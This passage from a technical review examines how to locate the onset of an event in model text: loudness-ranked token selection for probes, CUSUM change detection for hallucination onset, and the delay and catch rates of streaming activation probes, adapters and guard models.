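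loudness(h) = log Σ p(v | h), summed over the words v in the list

The direction list for GPT-OSS-20B has 446 tokens, covering words such as "left" and "right" and their variants and translations. The loudness is −0.5 at a point in the text where the lens gives these tokens a combined probability of 0.6, and −4.6 where the combined probability is 0.01.

The researchers selected the 20 loudest tokens in each chain of reasoning, and 20 random ones for comparison. To label a token, they cut the reasoning off there and made the model choose a move immediately. Linear probes then had to predict which of the four moves it chose. The scores are accuracies averaged over the four moves, so guessing gives 0.25:

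| Training tokens | Tested on loud tokens | Tested on random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 0.800 | 0.609 |
| Random | 0.751 | 0.655 |

Accuracy is 0.655 when the probe is trained and tested on random tokens, and 0.800 when it is trained and tested on loud ones. Testing the probe trained on random tokens on loud ones raises accuracy by 0.096, about two thirds of the difference. Training on loud tokens as well adds the remaining 0.049, but makes the probe worse on random tokens.

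The study keeps every chain of reasoning but selects tokens within each one, and its accuracy of 0.800 applies only to the selected tokens. Applying the probe at every token would give a much lower accuracy. The selection is legitimate if the aim is to find good places to apply the probe, and is misleading only if someone quotes 0.800 as the accuracy for the reasoning as a whole.

The gain was smaller when the method had to select one token from every sentence, including sentences that may have had little to do with direction. In that setting, a linear probe trained and tested on the loudest tokens scored 0.606, compared with 0.580 for one trained and tested on end-of-sentence punctuation.

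### Is a loud token just a direction word?

A probe could easily predict the next move just after the model has written "left", so Dimofte and colleagues removed all direction words and the two tokens on either side of each. These made up 28% of the tokens for GPT-OSS-20B. Probe accuracy still rose with loudness. Many of the loudest remaining tokens were coordinates, brackets and arrows that the model wrote while tracing a path.

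Because the labels came from the model's own forced answers, which was another concern, the researchers trained new probes to predict whether the goal was to the left or right of the agent, which they could read from the grid. For linear probes trained on loud tokens, accuracy rose from 0.60 on the quietest tenth of tokens to 0.91 on the loudest, where chance is 0.5. When the researchers instead ranked tokens by words about the grid's contents, accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that loud tokens are not simply rich in every kind of information.

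The lens indicates where to read, but it is poor at identifying the move itself. When the researchers used its top-rated direction as the prediction, accuracy at the selected layer was only 0.27, so extracting the answer still requires the probe.

The evidence covers one environment and two models. An attempt to decode the contents of the grid was inconclusive because the probes did poorly at both loud and random tokens. The method also needs an event with a recognisable vocabulary. Direction has such a vocabulary, but no list of words would pick out "Boston" as a wrong answer about Connecticut, because false statements can be about anything.

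Choosing the 20 loudest tokens always returns 20 tokens, even when the text doesn't discuss direction. Requiring a minimum loudness would avoid reading irrelevant tokens, but it might leave some texts with no tokens to read. The researcher would again have to drop those texts or score them by another rule.

### The onset as a change point

A monitor that reads a reply as the model writes it has to detect the onset without the text that follows. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The observations follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and the detector should raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it.

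Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies this theory to false statements in model replies. The onset θ is the first token that human annotators marked as false or unsupported. If the alarm comes at token τ, at or after the onset, the delay is τ − θ. Itkin measures false alarms by the average number of faithful tokens between them, so an average of 100 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% per token.

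A lower threshold for the alarm shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, a trade-off that *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, describes as its central problem. The standard method is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log(p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)))

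Here x_t is the detector's observation at token t, p₁ is the probability of that observation in false text, and p₀ is its probability in faithful text. The logarithm is positive when the observation is more probable in false text than in faithful text. The detector raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h.

In this invented run, the false statement begins at token 5:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
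|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at this token | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm comes at token 8, a delay of three tokens. A threshold of 2 would shorten the delay to one token, and a threshold of 0.5 would cause a false alarm at token 2. No single token has evidence above 1.5, so a detector that scored each token separately could not reach 3. The floor at zero keeps a long faithful passage from building up a negative total that later evidence would have to offset.

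The theory also gives a minimum average delay, which is roughly log(100)/D if false alarms may come no more than once every 100 tokens on average. D is the average evidence that each false token supplies. Itkin estimates D at 3.5 for the study's data, which gives a minimum of 4.6/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The formula is an approximation for long intervals between false alarms, and the estimate wrongly treats tokens as independent.

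### Delay with and without the missed onsets

Itkin tested detectors on 2,700 replies from RAGTruth, a collection of model replies based on supplied documents. Annotators had marked unsupported passages in 943 of these replies. The detectors used 33 features per token, including text statistics, the model's token probabilities, and a measure of whether the evidence supports the text. None of the features were activations, so the study does not measure how an activation probe would perform.

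The first two columns of figures below are Itkin's results at an average of 100 tokens between false alarms. The last column is an illustration that assumes a cost of 80 tokens for each onset the detector fails to catch:

| Detector | Delay among caught onsets | Onsets caught | Delay if each miss costs 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 | 31% | 64.7 |
| Decision trees for each token | 17.9 | 40% | 55.2 |
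| Recurrent network | 13.4 | 30% | 60.0 |
| Recurrent network with cumulative sum | 11.5 | 24% | 63.6 |

A recurrent network carries a memory from one token to the next. The two versions of this network catch under a third of onsets, and they detect those after 11 to 13 tokens on average. Itkin describes all the detectors as catching under a third, though the decision trees caught 40%.

Itkin also calculated an average delay that includes the failures, counting each failure's delay as the number of tokens left in the reply after the onset. This average was 56 to 66 tokens, about five times the average for successes alone.

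The ranking of the detectors can change too. The recurrent network with the cumulative sum has the shortest delay on the onsets it catches, but in the illustration the decision trees come first because they miss fewer. Itkin attributes most of the recurrent network's advantage over the linear detector to a better score for each token, and a smaller part to adding up evidence over time. But those comparisons also measure delay only on caught onsets, and each detector catches a different set, so a detector that catches only obvious cases will look fast. Comparing delays on the onsets that all the detectors caught would remove this problem.

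An alignment filter may inflate a probe's accuracy much less than this, because dropping missed onsets removes the failures by definition and an alignment filter does not. The longer average delay also depends on the penalty for a miss, which is larger when the model keeps writing, so the same detector would have a longer average delay on longer replies.

Counting failures is less of an issue in the classical theory because a factory monitor can keep running until it detects the fault, while a reply may end before the detector has gathered enough evidence. The classical measure can still leave out early alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, recommends measuring the expected delay only for cases where no alarm came before the change.

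Early alarms probably account for many of the failures in Itkin's study. A reply has about 120 tokens, so at a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, 70% of fully faithful replies would trigger at least one alarm if tokens were independent. When Itkin allowed one false alarm per 200 tokens instead of one per 50, the recurrent network with the cumulative sum caught 32% of onsets, up from 19%. A stricter threshold normally catches fewer onsets, but here it also prevents alarms that come too early to count.

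### Streaming checks that read activations

Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, measured delays for checks that read a model's internal states to detect unsafe content rather than false statements. They compared a probe on the model's activations, a separate guard model, and their own adapter, which adds a small number of trained weights to the model's upper layers and runs them alongside normal generation.

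They tested all three on 813 unsafe responses in which the first unsafe sentence was known. They set the thresholds so that at most 5% or 1% of safe responses would trigger an alarm, which is much stricter than the same percentage per token:

| Check | Caught at 5% | Median delay at 5% | Caught at 1% | Median delay at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |
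| Adapter | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |
| Guard model | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |

At the 1% limit, the probe missed more than half of the unsafe responses but had a median delay of 12 tokens, so the median seems to cover only the responses the probe caught. The guard model appears slower than the probe, but it caught more responses, and the extra ones may have been those that take longest to recognise.

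These checks caught far more than Itkin's detectors despite the stricter limit. However, unsafe content may be much easier to recognise than an unsupported claim, so the difference does not show that activations work better than text statistics.

In training the adapter, Zibakhsh and colleagues also kept examples whose onset was hard to find. They used the guard model to locate the onset in unsafe training responses, placing it at the first of two consecutive tokens that the guard labelled unsafe or controversial. They then labelled sampled tokens safe before that point and unsafe from there on. The guard found an onset in 88.4% of the responses. The researchers kept the other 11.6%, labelling the last token unsafe and the sampled earlier tokens safe. This avoids an alignment filter, but some of those earlier tokens probably belong to unsafe passages and are therefore mislabelled.

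### The first false token and the ones after it

Misplacing the onset by one token can matter a great deal. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) measured how well simple signals from a model's next-token predictions separate false tokens from faithful ones in RAGTruth replies from four models. The best signals had an AUROC close to 0.8 for the first token of a false passage, but the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens.

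This is probably because the model is uncertain when it begins a false claim and much less so in the tokens that follow. Several cities might be plausible at the start of a wrong answer, but after "Bos" the token "ton" is almost certain. The signal's strength at the first token also varied widely between replies, so locating the exact onset does not guarantee detection.

Suppose a method finds the onset exactly in 80% of false replies and is one token late in the rest. If the AUROC is 0.8 at the onset and 0.5 one token later, the overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.74. Dropping the replies where the method was late would raise it to 0.8, even if those replies were no harder to classify than the others.

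Reading a token after the event may reduce accuracy less with activations, because they carry information forward from earlier tokens. Orgad and colleagues even detected errors better at the last token of an answer than at the first. But in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tested activations from the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 on passages rather than short answers, and a small neural network using those activations had an AUROC of 0.900 for first tokens and 0.716 for later ones.

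The first token was again easier to detect, but the later ones were well above chance. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the second study's AUROC for first tokens counts later false tokens as negatives, along with the faithful ones. A classifier could score higher by recognising the kinds of words that tend to begin a passage. The figures also come from a single training run.

Only 265 of the 10,985 test tokens were onsets. When onsets are this rare, a network with an AUROC of 0.900 can still be too inaccurate to locate them automatically. The same kind of network found 39% of the onsets, and 32% of the tokens it flagged were correct, which means about 103 onsets found and 220 false detections. Some of the false detections may have been only a token or two from a real onset, but they still count as errors here.

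Smoothing the labels, as *CORTEX* does, can erase short events. Its formula sets the probability that neighbouring tokens share a label at 0.993. A single false word in a faithful passage requires two label changes, into the false state and back out. Even if the detector gives that word a score of 0.99, its smoothed score falls below 0.01 when the surrounding tokens look clearly faithful. The method suits the long passages that annotators mark in RAGTruth better than a one-word error such as "Boston". It also uses the tokens after each word as well as those before it, so it can't flag an error while the reply is still being generated.

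Gupta and Buscaldi instead tried a larger classifier that considers the whole sequence and rules out impossible labels, such as the continuation of a false passage that never began. On SmolLM2, 54% of the onsets it flagged were correct, but it found only 23% of the real ones (about 61 of 265). A researcher who used it to align texts and kept only those with a detected onset would lose most of the false passages, and nearly half of the detected onsets would be at the wrong token.
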